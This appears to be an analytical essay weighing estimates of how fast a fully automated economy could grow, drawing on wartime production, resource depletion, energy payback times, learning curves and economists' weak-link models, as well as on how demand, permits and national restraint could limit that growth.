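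At the wartime pace, machinery could grow 16-fold in four years. It would have to grow more than that, because its share of total output must rise 16-fold while total output is also growing. A first doubling of the whole economy in four to six years is therefore plausible, but a faster one is unlikely. Peacetime booms have been slower. Davidson and Hadshar give a two-year doubling time for solar panels and electric cars, and at that pace 16-fold growth would take eight years.

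Supply chain delays were also long. Time magazine traced the weapons in use in early 1942 to machine tools manufacturers ordered in late 1940. The plants that used those tools opened in 1941, and most of the weapons took about six months to reach the fighting. Tools built in 1942 would therefore affect the war only in late 1943 or 1944. A power station built with new machinery would have to wait for similar steps.

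Gropman argues that American war production was impressive but not miraculous. Industrial output rose by 45% between 1941 and 1944, only slightly more than the 38% gain between 1921 and 1924. Most weapons came from factories that had previously made civilian goods or that the government had paid to build. The country also began with many unemployed workers, whose number fell from 8.1 million in 1940 to 0.7 million in 1944.

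Longer hours helped as well. Manufacturing employment rose by 63% between 1939 and 1944, and the average working week grew from 37.7 to 45.2 hours. If factory hours rose by that much, the total hours worked in factories nearly doubled. This could account for all of the rise in industrial production if it doubled, as Gropman says in one place, but only about two-thirds of it if it tripled, as he says in another. (The two-thirds is measured in continuous growth, where successive gains add.)

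In 1944, shortages of plants and materials had largely ended and labour was the only really tight resource, according to the War Production Board's *War Production in 1944* (1945). The main difficulty was finding people with particular skills in particular places. Robots could have relieved that shortage, which supports Binder's view that an automated economy could keep growing after a human one had run out of spare workers.

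Most of what the United States produced for the Second World War did not help its economy grow, because tanks and bombers add nothing to a country's ability to make more of them. By 1944 the country was using 40% of its output for the war, yet total output was still far from doubling. An automated economy would put a similar or larger share into machines that make more machines. The war therefore doesn't show how fast such an economy would grow, and no country has tried this with robots in place of workers.

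Wartime officials also took years to approach the coordination that Binder's planner has from the first day. The government set up its first board to study mobilization in August 1939, but did not create an office able to settle disputes between all the competing agencies until May 1943. That June, a third of the shipyards on the West Coast were still behind schedule. AI planners might have calculated each industry's needs much faster, but the agencies were also fighting over workers and materials.

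### Early mistakes, cautious investors and a head start

Binder assumes that companies already know how to build and run automated plants. The first plants would probably take longer, because engineers would have to find out which machines jammed or wore out unexpectedly before they could correct later designs. Even if the lag eventually fell to half a year, a one-year lag early on would make the first doubling take longer than the 4.3 years in the table.

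Investors might also hesitate, though Binder expects them to invest heavily because an automated factory would cost little more than an ordinary one and need no workers. In this account, they would outbid other buyers for machinery and builders, and the shortage of machines would attract money into making more of them. The prices of physical goods would rise at first, idle factories would reopen, and more people might work in manufacturing for a while.

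Wartime machine-tool makers had good reason to be cautious about expanding, even when orders were plentiful, because their tools lasted a long time. In a survey of about 121,000 tools that Time cites, 67% had been in use since before 1928. A firm that expanded to make ten years' worth of tools in one year could expect few orders afterwards. The American government took on much of this kind of risk in other industries. According to Gropman, it supplied 97% of the money to build synthetic rubber plants and 85% for military explosives plants. Suppliers of robot factories might want similar guarantees before expanding, unless they were convinced demand would keep doubling.

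The change-over would be shorter if companies had built some automated factories before AI could do every task. The stage of AI-directed human work that Davidson and Hadshar expect to come first could also shorten it. In Binder's simple formula, with g = 0.6, k = 3 and 13% investment, the first doubling takes 3.0 years instead of 4.5 if the automated sector already has a tenth of the capital it needs to match the old economy. If investors hesitated for a year and a half, that would cancel out the gain.

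## What would slow or speed growth as it continues

Binder estimates that a fully automated economy could double roughly once a year with today's ores, fuels and production methods, but all of these would change as the economy grew. Each doubling would use up good ore and cheap oil, but engineers would learn to build machines faster and at lower cost.

### Poorer ores

Mining companies generally dig the richest deposits first. If the remaining ore contains half as much metal, they have to dig, crush and process twice as much rock for each tonne, which takes about twice as much equipment. Binder therefore assumes that the mining capital needed per tonne of metal is proportional to

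1 / (share of metal in the ore).

This probably matters most for copper. The copper content of mined ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to about 0.5% today. People have mined roughly 800 million tonnes of copper, and nearly all of it is still in use in buildings, cables and machines. An economy twice as large would need about another 800 million tonnes.

| Size of the economy | Total copper ever mined | Copper content of the ore | Mining capital per tonne |
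| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Today | 800 million tonnes | 0.5% | 1× |
| 2× | 1,600 million tonnes | 0.37% | 1.4× |
| 5× | 4,000 million tonnes | 0.25% | 2.0× |
| 10× | 8,000 million tonnes | 0.15% | 3.3× |

The last row is doubtful because a tenfold expansion would take another 7,200 million tonnes of copper, and geologists put total resources, including undiscovered deposits, at 5,000 to 6,000 million. Miners would also be approaching ore that contains about 0.1% copper. Below that level, copper atoms are scattered through ordinary rock instead of forming separate mineral grains. Extracting them would mean breaking down the rock chemically, which takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

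Manufacturers would probably replace much of the copper with aluminium before then. An aluminium cable has to be about 1.6 times as thick in cross-section to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much, and most overhead power lines already use aluminium. The metal makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust, so a shortage of ore would not limit the switch. Smelting takes about 15 megawatt-hours of electricity per tonne of aluminium. Replacing 800 million tonnes of copper with 400 million tonnes of aluminium would take about 6,000 terawatt-hours, or roughly 4% of the energy the world now uses in a year.

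Binder estimates that poorer metal ores would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 per year. The effect is small because a fast-growing economy needs far more steel than copper, and the best iron ores contain only about twice as much iron as the worst. Even in an economy ten times as large, mining a tonne of iron would take at most 1.4 times as much capital.

### Magnets for robot motors

Robots depend more than most machines on rare earths, a group of metals used to make strong magnets for compact motors. Mines produced about 390,000 tonnes of rare-earth oxides in 2024, and known reserves exceed 90 million tonnes. Dysprosium is the scarce one. It makes up 2–4% of magnets that work at high temperatures and comes mainly from clays in southern China and Myanmar. Rare earths occur together in fixed proportions, so miners have to process 50 to 100 tonnes of rare earths for each extra tonne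 of dysprosium.

Suppose, for illustration, that a humanoid contains 3 kg of magnets with 3% dysprosium. Ten million humanoids a year would need 900 tonnes of dysprosium, which would require processing 45,000 to 90,000 tonnes of rare earths, at most a quarter of 2024 output. For the first few years, the supply of reducers would limit production more than the supply of rare earths. A billion humanoids a year would require 12 to 23 times the 2024 output of rare earths and would use up present reserves in 10 to 20 years.

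Motors that run cooler need less dysprosium, and some motors need no rare earths. Ferrite magnets, the common cheap kind, hold only about a tenth as much magnetic energy for their size as rare-earth magnets, so motors that use them are bulkier. The extra bulk is a serious problem in a robot's wrist, though it matters little in a conveyor belt.

### Oil and its replacements

Copper stays in use after it is mined, whereas most oil is burned. Oil companies have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels and could recover about 1,500 billion more. Binder estimates that 500 billion of the barrels already used went into making today's capital, for example as fuel for construction and for producing materials. At that rate, growing the economy to four times its size would take three more copies of that capital and use all the remaining recoverable oil.

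In practice the shortage would come sooner, because people would also burn oil for transport and heating during the build-up. Binder puts the total at 700 to 1,000 billion barrels per copy, which would exhaust the supply when capital reached about 2.5 to 3 times today's level.

These figures may overstate the problem. As one of Binder's readers pointed out, companies already turn coal and natural gas into liquid fuel commercially, and smelters and power stations use much less oil than other fossil fuels. By Binder's figures, natural gas would last until the economy was 8 to 10 times as large, and coal would last longer, but burning that much coal would be catastrophic for the climate.

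The alternative is electricity from other sources, which at present takes much more capital. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4 Cheap Power* compares two versions of an automated economy without offices for human staff. With today's fuels, and ignoring construction delays, the economy grows at 1.15 per year and doubles in about 7 months. If electricity from present-day solar farms replaces fossil fuels, growth falls to 0.48 per year and the doubling time rises to 17 months.

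Growth is limited by the time power equipment takes to generate as much electricity as was used to make it, including the electricity its suppliers used. This takes about 0.08 years for today's mix of power stations and 1.57 years for solar farms. Even if nothing else limited them, solar farms could not grow faster than 1/1.57, or 0.64, per year, and the rest of the economy could not outgrow them for long.

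That comparison does not appear to include batteries, which would slow growth further. Binder's earlier estimates do include a case with storage. They also show slower growth with solar or nuclear power than with fossil fuels, even after allowing for depletion. He expects the gap to narrow as solar equipment and batteries get cheaper. One reader objected that he had allowed for only four hours of storage, too little for reliable solar power. Binder agreed and said that longer storage can be expensive. Nuclear power needs less storage, but its large plants take years to build.

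### Production methods for cheap labour

Full automation would make labour cheap and raise the returns investors expect from about 5% a year today. In his third instalment, Binder asks how much faster the economy could grow with methods suited to these conditions, using only technology that exists or once existed. He starts from a growth rate of 0.68 per year, which already accounts for the cost of robots and computing and the construction delays he expects with AI in charge.

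He is most confident about removing what companies buy only because they employ people. Companies would no longer need payroll systems, most office buildings or much of their management. Lorries would not need cabs, and factories would not need washrooms. He roughly guesses that such features account for 10% of the cost of vehicles and factory buildings, but the largest saving comes from offices. Together these changes raise growth to 0.88 per year.

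Running every plant like the best ones adds less. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile produces about 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs. Only about a third of this spread comes from things AI could plausibly improve, such as management and computer use. Much of the rest comes from prices, location or errors in the data. The gain for an average plant is therefore only about 12%, and Binder assumes that half of it is saved labour, which would be nearly free anyway. His figure is far below the tripling that Davidson and Hadshar expect from better-run firms, which is a reason to doubt their estimate.

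A fast-growing economy would also want cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. The yearly cost of owning a machine is roughly

price × (required rate of return + 1 / lifetime in years).

Fast growth can make less durable machines the better choice. Suppose one machine costs $100,000 and lasts 30 years, and a flimsier one costs $60,000 and lasts five. At a 5% return, the durable machine costs about $8,300 a year and the flimsy one $15,000. In an economy that doubles every year, the required return is about 69%, so the durable machine costs about $72,000 a year and the flimsy one $53,000. The flimsy machine is then the better choice because the extra $40,000 would earn more in another factory.

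How far engineers could take this is uncertain. Foundations still have to carry their loads, and cables their current. Binder's limits for each type of equipment come from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and he says no measurements support them. About half the gain comes from lighter or less durable buildings.

Companies could also use more robots and fewer specialised machines. Binder estimates that a robot and its computing cost about 8% of the wage of the workers they replace. If firms respond as they have to past changes in wages, half of all industries would cut their other equipment per unit of output by more than half. But the evidence comes from small changes in wages, and Binder applies it to a fall of more than 90% in labour costs. He warns against taking the results too seriously.

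### Going back to older methods

Binder applies his calculation to government tables going back to 1947 and finds that the maximum rate at which American industry could grow its capital, if labour were free, has more than halved since then. Manufacturers replaced workers with machines over those decades, which raised output per worker but also increased the equipment needed for each tonne of product. A 1947 steel mill with 50 workers and simple machinery might therefore suit a robot economy better than a modern mill with five workers and far more equipment.

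Binder lets each industry use the best method from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017. Robots and computers always come from 2017. Many products have changed too much to compare, so only 97 of the 398 industries can exchange goods between years. An older method also brings everything that went with it, so a 1972 aluminium smelter comes with 1972 construction firms and lawyers.

| Methods | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
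| --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 methods | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Without offices and services for human staff | 0.88 | 9 months |
| Also with older methods for the most comparable goods | 1.12 | 7 months |
| 2017 methods with all four changes from the previous section | 1.28–1.41 | about 6 months |
| Older methods for all 97 industries, with three of the changes | 1.69–1.84 | 4.5–5 months |

The last row omits the separate estimate for replacing machines with robots because the older methods already include that change. Binder's overall estimate is a growth rate of 1 to 2 per year, at which the economy would double every four to eight months.

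The third row is the most convincing case for using older methods, because it compares goods in physical units such as tonnes and kilowatt-hours. For many of the other goods, Binder has to use prices adjusted for inflation, which may hide improvements in quality. Some of the equipment added since 1947 probably also reduces pollution. He has the least confidence in the large shift from machines to robots, the more extreme cuts in durability, and the gain from better management when he applies it to older plants. Older methods also need more robots, so they would lose some of their advantage if robots or computing were expensive.

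Energy limits could undo much of this gain. Binder did not recalculate resource depletion for the new methods. An economy that doubles every six months grows fourfold in a year, after which oil would be scarce. If it then relied on today's solar farms, it could not keep growing at 1 to 2 per year. To sustain that rate, it would also need a power system that could reproduce itself much faster.

### Learning curves

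Manufacturers usually find ways to make a product more cheaply as they make more of it. A learning curve describes this as a fixed percentage fall in cost for every doubling of output. If it takes n doublings to halve the cost, each doubling lowers it by

1 − 2^(−1/n).

Davidson and Hadshar collected estimates of n for different industries. The last column converts them into percentages.

| Industry | Doublings needed to halve cost | Fall in cost per doubling |
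| --- | --- | --- |
| Robots | 1 | 50% |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 | 24–50% |
| Chemicals | 1–10 | 7–50% |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2–5 | 13–29% |
| Energy | 2–10 | 7–29% |
| Agriculture | 2–10 | 7–29% |
| Whole economy | 3 | 21% |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 | 97% |

The robot figure comes from the investment firm ARK Invest, which does not publish its raw data. The chip figure of 0.2 looks wrong for a learning curve. It probably measures something else, since it comes from a study of how much research technological progress requires. A reader of Davidson and Hadshar's note suggested that chip costs fall by 20–30% per doubling, so halving them would take two or three doublings.

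Davidson and Hadshar infer that robot numbers would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate rises steadily, doubling with every three doublings in robot numbers. The first three doublings then take 2.4 years, the next three take 1.2, and the three after that take 0.6. The total stays below about 4.8 years, however many doublings follow. If the growth rate instead doubles with every doubling in robot numbers, the limit is two years, and if it doubles with every five, the limit is about 7.7 years.

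Nothing physical can grow without limit in a few years, so the pattern must eventually break down. Construction delays would limit the acceleration, and cheaper robots would add little to growth unless factories, mines and power stations became cheaper too.

Engineers would also still need time to find out how long new machines last. But another reader argued that superintelligent AI would learn more from each doubling than human engineers do. Both effects are plausible, and past learning curves do not show which would be larger.

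### Fruit flies, rats and algae

To estimate how fast robots could eventually copy themselves, Davidson and Hadshar look at animals. Fruit fly populations can double in days, and rat populations in about six weeks. Bacteria are faster, but Davidson and Hadshar doubt that anything so simple could build complex machines. They conclude that a doubling time of days or weeks is a reasonable upper bound on how fast robots could multiply. A reader correctly objected that engineers might do better, since evolution had no reason to find the fastest possible design. The animal examples show that these speeds are possible, but they don't establish a maximum.

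However, neither animal shows that industry could double so quickly. A fruit fly eats sugars and proteins that other organisms have made, much as a robot factory with low closure relies on finished motors and chips. A tonne of rats doubling every six weeks would become about 400 tonnes in a year, but only if somebody supplied all the feed.

Plants and algae are a fairer comparison because they build themselves from sunlight, air, water and minerals. Duckweed can double in days, and the fastest algae in a couple of hours. But *Part 4* points out that algae cannot generate electricity, form large stable structures or send energy over long distances, so nothing like them could power an industrial economy.

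One reader suggested growing large amounts of fly-like tissue and reshaping it into big biological robots, much as a caterpillar turns into a butterfly. Those robots would build ordinary mines and factories. Nobody has made anything like this. Even if it worked, it would speed up the supply of workers, but the mines and factories would still take time to build.

### How fast a power system could copy itself

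Today's solar panels take about a year to produce the energy needed to make another panel. Because of this energy payback time, growth that relies on them cannot exceed about 1 per year, or a doubling every eight months. Binder estimates how much decades of engineering could shorten the payback time without atomic-scale manufacturing.

His panel is a thin plastic film that robots would roll out over the ground and fix with steel staples. It has to last only a year. A square metre takes about 4 megajoules to make and delivers about 40 watts on average, so it takes 1.2 days to generate the energy used to make it. The whole system, including wiring, batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line, takes about 10 days. That would fall to about three days if the materials were made with the minimum energy that thermodynamics allows.

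The factories that make all this also take energy to build, and fast growth leaves less time to spread that energy over their output. With a growth rate g per day, the limit is

10.4g + 154g² = 1.

The first term covers the energy that goes directly into the power system, and the second covers the factories. Solving the equation gives g = 0.054 per day, or a doubling every 13 days. Production delays raise the doubling time to 16 days. Binder finds limits on the doubling time of between about ten days and a month for different versions of the system, even if each step in the supply chain adds as many as 12 days of transport and waiting.

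Some of the factory figures are optimistic. Binder's delivery vehicles, for example, need 38 days to carry enough goods to make up for the energy used to build them, compared with 732 days for today's trucking industry. Using the trucking industry's figure would raise the doubling time only from 13 days to about 16, so the result does not depend heavily on any single assumption of this kind. The components might not last a year outdoors, which is a larger uncertainty. Companies do not yet produce these solar cells at scale, and researchers have tested one of the battery catalysts for only hundreds of hours.

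The calculation sets a limit for power supply, not for the whole economy. Robots, vehicles and chips need longer supply chains, which Binder thinks could be a tighter constraint than power. With today's methods for everything else, the maximum growth rate would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5 per year even if energy were free.

### From sunlight to 100 trillion robots

A reader might accept that robots could double in days eventually but doubt that the technology would get that far before the Earth ran out of room. Davidson and Hadshar answer this with a calculation based on sunlight. About 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reach the Earth. If 5% of this powers robots that use 100 watts each, like a human body, the number of robots is

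0.05 × 2 × 10¹⁷ / 100 = 10¹⁴,

or 100 trillion. That is a billion times as many as the roughly 100,000 humanoids built so far, and reaching it takes about 30 doublings. Starting from a one-year doubling time, they apply their range of learning curves. The doubling time falls to about six days if costs halve every five doublings, to nine hours if they halve every three, and to a fraction of a second if they halve every time. The last result is physically absurd, which shows that the method contains no limit on how fast a machine can work.

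The amount of sunlight available has a fairly small effect on the doubling time. In *Part 4*, covering all land with panels provides 6 × 10¹⁵ watts, less than the 10¹⁶ that Davidson and Hadshar assume, and Binder's robots draw about 1,000 watts each. With both figures, there would be enough power for about 6 trillion robots, and the slowest learning curve would give a doubling time of about ten days instead of six.

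The number of past doublings matters much more. Humanoids are new, so their production could double 30 times, but people have made steel, cement and machine tools for generations, so output of those has fewer doublings left. World energy use is about 18 terawatts, and covering all land with solar panels would raise it about 330-fold, which is only 8.4 doublings. If total industrial output grew in proportion, a one-year doubling time would fall to about seven weeks with the learning curve for the whole economy, or to just under four months if costs halved every five doublings. The doubling time would fall to about a day only if the cost of all industrial equipment halved with every doubling.

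Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that factories and infrastructure might improve with experience more slowly than robots do, and so slow growth. The calculation is therefore weak evidence for doubling times of hours or days.

### Smaller machines and waste heat

Davidson and Hadshar also argue that smaller machines can copy themselves faster. If engineers shrink a machine to a fifth of its length, width and height, its arm has a fifth of the distance to travel, so at the same speed it completes five times as many movements an hour. The machine and the parts it handles both weigh 1/125 as much, so it processes its own weight in a fifth of the time.

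In a rough calculation for a self-copying machine shop, an engineer chose this fivefold reduction and estimated a doubling time of about five weeks. The tiny machines would mostly build more tiny machines, and a small share would make full-sized goods. If full-sized machines took 25 weeks to double, tiny ones starting in equal numbers would outweigh them in total after about ten months.

Not everything speeds up as machines get smaller. The engineer named ovens, heat flow and electric motors as exceptions. Small parts also need finer tolerances, and a mine still has to break up the same rock. The minimum energy needed to make a kilogram of aluminium is the same whatever the size of the machines. According to Binder, even nanotechnology would take weeks to double if it had to store power overnight and send it across a country. If it did everything locally, he could not rule out a doubling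 time of several days on energy grounds alone.

Fast copying also releases a lot of heat. If making a kilogram of industrial equipment takes an amount of energy e, an industry that grows at a rate g uses power equal to

g × e

for each kilogram it already has. Suppose e is 50 megajoules, between Binder's figures for steel and aluminium. An industry that doubles every year uses about 1 watt per kilogram, similar to a human body. If it doubles every day, it uses 400 watts per kilogram, and a 10,000-tonne factory needs 4 gigawatts, as much as several large power stations produce. Some of this energy stays in the metals, but much of it becomes heat. Small machines cool easily on their own because they have a large surface for their weight. Thousands of layers of them packed together do not, so they would need coolant or more space, which means longer transport distances.

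Heat could also limit the total size of industry. Solar panels mostly use energy that the ground would have absorbed anyway, but fusion, which one reader expected to outperform solar power, would add new heat. The Earth absorbs about 70% of the sunlight that reaches it, so 10¹⁶ watts of fusion power would increase its heat supply by about 7%. The heat it radiates rises with the fourth power of temperature, so the planet would warm by roughly 5°C, apart from any greenhouse effect. Energy use would reach 10¹⁶ watts after about nine doublings from today's 18 terawatts.

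## What could keep growth below the physical maximum

The calculations so far describe how fast an economy could grow if machines, ores and energy were the only limits. Many economists expect much slower growth even with very capable AI, mainly because they think some work will still need people.

### How a few slow tasks hold back output

The Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti develop this argument in detail in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They describe production as a large set of tasks, each performed by either machines or people. Every task is essential, so extra output from one only partly makes up for a shortage of another. They call the scarcest tasks weak links.

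How easily one task can stand in for another depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution. At σ = 0.5, the value in their January 2026 version, two groups of tasks combine as

1/Y = m/M + h/H.

Here Y is total output, M is the output of machine tasks and H is the output of human tasks, all relative to today, while m and h are the shares of today's costs that go to machine tasks and human tasks. Suppose both shares are one half and people produce the same amount as before. If machines do ten times as much, total output rises by a factor of 1.8. If they do a thousand times as much, total output still doesn't quite double.

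If machines became infinitely good at a group of tasks and nothing else changed, output would rise by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ)),

where s is the group's share of costs.

| Tasks that machines do infinitely well | Share of costs | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software | 2% | 1.01× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| All cognitive work | 33% | 1.19× | 1.50× | 3.38× |

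At σ = 0.3, infinitely productive machines for all cognitive work would make the economy only about a fifth larger.

History gives this argument some support. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Jones's remark that a desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s. Yet American income per person kept growing by about 2% a year, as it had through electrification and the spread of the car. This is good evidence that enormous progress on some tasks need not speed up growth, but weaker evidence about what would happen if machines took over the last human tasks, because no earlier technology did that.

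### Fitting the model to past automation

To project the model forward, Jones and Tonetti needed past rates of automation, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list 150 essential tasks for each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one in different years. By these estimates, machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. In slides for the same paper, Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines took over an average of 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, and 4.2% in the computer industry.

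They infer from these rates and official productivity figures that machines have improved at their tasks at least 5 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. In this account, most past growth came from moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines.

The model then adds a feedback loop. Part of output funds research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and funds more research. Growth speeds up slowly. Output per person is about 4% higher in 2040 than it would be if growth stayed constant, and 19% higher in 2060.

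The feedback is strong enough to make growth infinite eventually. Jones and Tonetti measure its strength with a number Φ, and growth explodes whenever Φ is above 1. They estimate that it is 1.4. In a simplified version that starts from growth of 1.4% a year, the explosion comes after

1 / ((1.4 − 1) × 0.014) = 178 years.

All these results are preliminary, and small changes in the assumptions alter them greatly. If AI also made research 25% more productive, the gain after 20 years would be 22% instead of 4%. In March, Jones and Tonetti lowered σ to 0.3, revised other figures, and put the gain in 2060 at 13%. They also added a scenario in which machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry. In that scenario, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must still do some essential tasks.

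In January they called their use of ChatGPT the weak link in their results. The March version shows that if the true automation rate was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap between how fast machines and people improve falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

### If one task in twenty stays human

Binder estimates that production could grow twentyfold with people still doing one task in 20. This assumes that workers replaced by machines move to the remaining task.

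The table of infinitely productive machines leaves this movement out, but Jones and Tonetti's full model includes it. In a simple case where people are equally good at every task, reducing the number of human tasks to 1/n of what it was lets output grow by a factor of up to

n^(1 / (1 − σ))

once machines are plentiful. For n = 20, this is 20 if tasks can't replace one another at all (σ = 0), 72 at σ = 0.3 and 400 at σ = 0.5. Binder's twentyfold growth is therefore the most pessimistic case of the weak-link model.

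However, it matters which tasks he counts. By Jones and Tonetti's figures, people now do only 19% of all tasks. If that share fell to 5%, machines would have taken over about three-quarters of today's human work, and output could grow only 3.8-fold at σ = 0. Twentyfold growth requires machines to take over 95% of the work people still do. The replaced workers would also have to learn the remaining tasks. If one of these were installing chip-making equipment, an accountant would need years of training, and the number of trained installers would have to double as fast as the number of factories.

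So the two sides disagree more about how soon machines could take over the work than about how far output could grow. The table shows how long automating 95% of today's human tasks would take at different constant rates.

| Share of remaining human tasks automated each year | Time until 5% of today's human tasks remain |
| --- | --- |
| 1.7% (American private business) | 176 years |
| 4.2% (computer industry) | 71 years |
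| 10% | 30 years |
| 30% | 10 years |

Jones and Tonetti extrapolate from decades in which engineers mostly built a different machine for each task, whereas Binder starts his calculation after AI can do all industrial work. A general-purpose AI might make thousands of tasks automatable at about the same time, which would make the historical rate a poor guide.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a reply to Jones, predicts that robots will match a typical worker at general physical labour around the end of this decade. It forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest of Jones's more recent scenarios. Its main evidence is that AI systems can complete increasingly long tasks on computers. The prediction depends on the same trend holding for physical work, and the small jobs that humanoids did in factories in 2026 are weak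 evidence that it will.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, more convincingly criticizes Jones and Tonetti's model for assuming that research improves machines at every task according to a fixed pattern. Real companies would aim their research at whichever tasks were holding up production, because automating those would be the most profitable. The remaining tasks might still be the hardest, but they would receive far more money and attention than they do now.

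Growth also depends on which parts of the economy still need people. Jones and Tonetti give five examples of work that people will probably do for several more decades: caring for a confused dementia patient at night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sport. Only the rewiring resembles the work of building factories, and a new plant designed for robots would be easier to wire than an old building. If people kept only the other four jobs, machines could go on building machines, though services would become expensive compared with goods.

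Slow economic growth and an industrial explosion could then happen at the same time. In the first example above, machine output grew a thousandfold while total output did not quite double. Jones and Tonetti measure total output, including services, while Binder measures physical production.

Their slow growth also comes partly from an assumption about investment. In the March version, each unit of capital initially produces about 0.4 units of output a year, 5% of capital wears out each year, and the economy always invests 20% of its output. Even if this capital needed no workers, it would at first grow at a rate of only 0.03 per year (0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05). If owners reinvested 80% of output, it would grow at 0.27 per year and double in 2.6 years.

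### Who would buy the output?

Companies build factories because they expect to sell what the factories make, and the final buyer is usually a consumer. If production doubled every year, people might soon have all the goods they wanted. Those who had lost their jobs to robots might want more but be unable to afford it.

Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, not counting new luxuries such as custom-built mansions. A tenfold increase takes 3.3 doublings. Demand for that living standard could therefore sustain the build-up and the first few years of rapid growth, but probably not decades of annual doubling.

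Lost wages are mainly a problem of distribution. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of goods, workers earn 60 and spend all of it, and owners earn the other 40. If automation cuts wages to 20, the owners earn 80. All the goods still sell if the owners spend or invest the extra 40, or if the government taxes it and gives it to people who will spend it. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) notes that rich countries already redistribute a lot of income and that a fully automated economy would have far more to share. If governments act too late, however, spending could fall and factories could close even though they were physically able to grow.

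Investment could take the place of consumption for some years, because most customers in a fast-growing industrial economy would be other producers. A mine would buy excavators, and the excavator factory would buy steel. A company that owned the whole chain could expand without selling anything to the public, but its owners would still need a reason to build more factories. If they expected consumer demand to level off in five years, they would stop ordering new machine tools well before then, because the tools would last longer than the orders that justified buying them.

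Military rivalry could give countries and companies a reason to reinvest most of their output. Binder expects them to do so to keep up with competitors, since a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. A government could also order factories directly, even if they would never make a profit.

This could plausibly replace consumer demand, but only while governments are preparing for a distant conflict and have time to build factories before weapons.

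### Adoption, permits and land

Useful technologies often spread slowly. Jones says that electricity and computers took 50 years to change the economy, and that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after they raced across a desert in 2005. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton advised hospitals to stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists than there were then, and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of their job.

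A company may also decline to use an AI that can do a job. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), an economic model of rapid AI adoption, lists among the reasons the need to check the AI's work, accept liability for its mistakes and fit it into existing systems. These costs would be high for a robot that handled molten steel near people, but lower in a new plant with no human staff.

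Binder thinks slow adoption would at worst delay an industrial explosion by a few years, a short time compared with the uncertainty about when capable AI will arrive. He expects AI workers to spread more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like cars or trains, and notes that people adopted generative AI faster than they adopted the personal computer or the internet.

His reply works for a one-time delay, but a limit on how many projects officials can approve each year would be more serious. Suppose 100 automated factories could double in number every year, but officials approve only 100 new ones a year. After four years there would be 500 factories instead of 1,600, and their growth rate would keep falling. AI could prepare and check applications in minutes, but public hearings, court cases and elections would still take months or years.

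Disputes over land would probably make such limits more common. By Binder's figures, a tenfold increase in energy use would need solar panels on about 3% of the world's land, an area larger than India. Companies could put many of the panels in deserts, but people living near the power lines, mines and factories could still object to them.

### Would restraint last?

A country might also choose not to grow this fast. Jones points out that if a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American output per head. People who thought AI-run industry carried a risk of that size could reasonably give up a lot of growth to avoid it. Jones also argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring the harms sooner, because damage to a single link can be very destructive.

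Binder doubts that restraint would last. If one American state banned the robots, companies would build in a neighboring state. If the United States gave them up and China did not, China would soon have a much larger industrial base. Even if both countries agreed to stop, they would have to keep every other country from importing or developing the technology, and the temptation would never go away.

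Suppose countries with 1% of the world's industry allow full automation and their industry grows at a continuous rate of 0.6 per year, while industry everywhere else stays the same size. In less than eight years, these countries would have as much industry as the rest of the world combined.

They could do so only if they had everything a growing industrial base needs. A small country would at first have to import advanced chips, precision gearboxes and perhaps the AI itself, and the few countries that make these could refuse to sell them. Governments can impose such controls quickly. Binder mentions that the United States restricted exports of Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, within days of its release. The restriction was temporary, which fits his view that restraint is hard to sustain, but one product is weak evidence about a whole industry.

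Local bans are easier to avoid. A company that can't get a grid connection for a data centre in one state can apply in another or build its own power station. It still loses time if the new site has few suppliers or too little power, and it can't move nearby if several neighbouring states impose the same ban.

Binder compares AI workers to arriving labourers, but immigration is an awkward precedent for his argument. Voters in rich countries have clearly been willing to restrict it for generations, even though many employers would profit from having more workers, and competition between countries has not ended the restrictions. The pressure to admit robots would be stronger, because they would bring much larger gains, including military ones.

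The argument from competition also assumes that each country would rather race ahead than stop, even if its rivals stopped too. That may be true if the prize is wealth or military power. If the main danger is losing control of AI, the winner would face it too, so every country would have a reason to keep an agreement it could verify. Mines, power stations and large factories are hard to hide, so a secret industrial build-up might be easier to detect than secret work on software.

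### Possible or probable?

According to the comment posted with Moorhouse's interview, Binder's work is little help in judging how likely rapid growth is. The same is true of every growth rate calculated by assuming full automation. Such a rate also depends on owners reinvesting most of what they make and on governments allowing it.

A forecast would require an estimate of the chance that each condition is met. Suppose, for illustration, that machines have a 70% chance of becoming able to do all the work by some date, that owners would then have a 70% chance of reinvesting enough, and that governments would then have a 70% chance of allowing it. The chance of all three is 34%. Growth could still be fast in some of the other 66% of cases, because a condition can be partly met. An economy that reinvested less or faced stricter permits might still double every five years.

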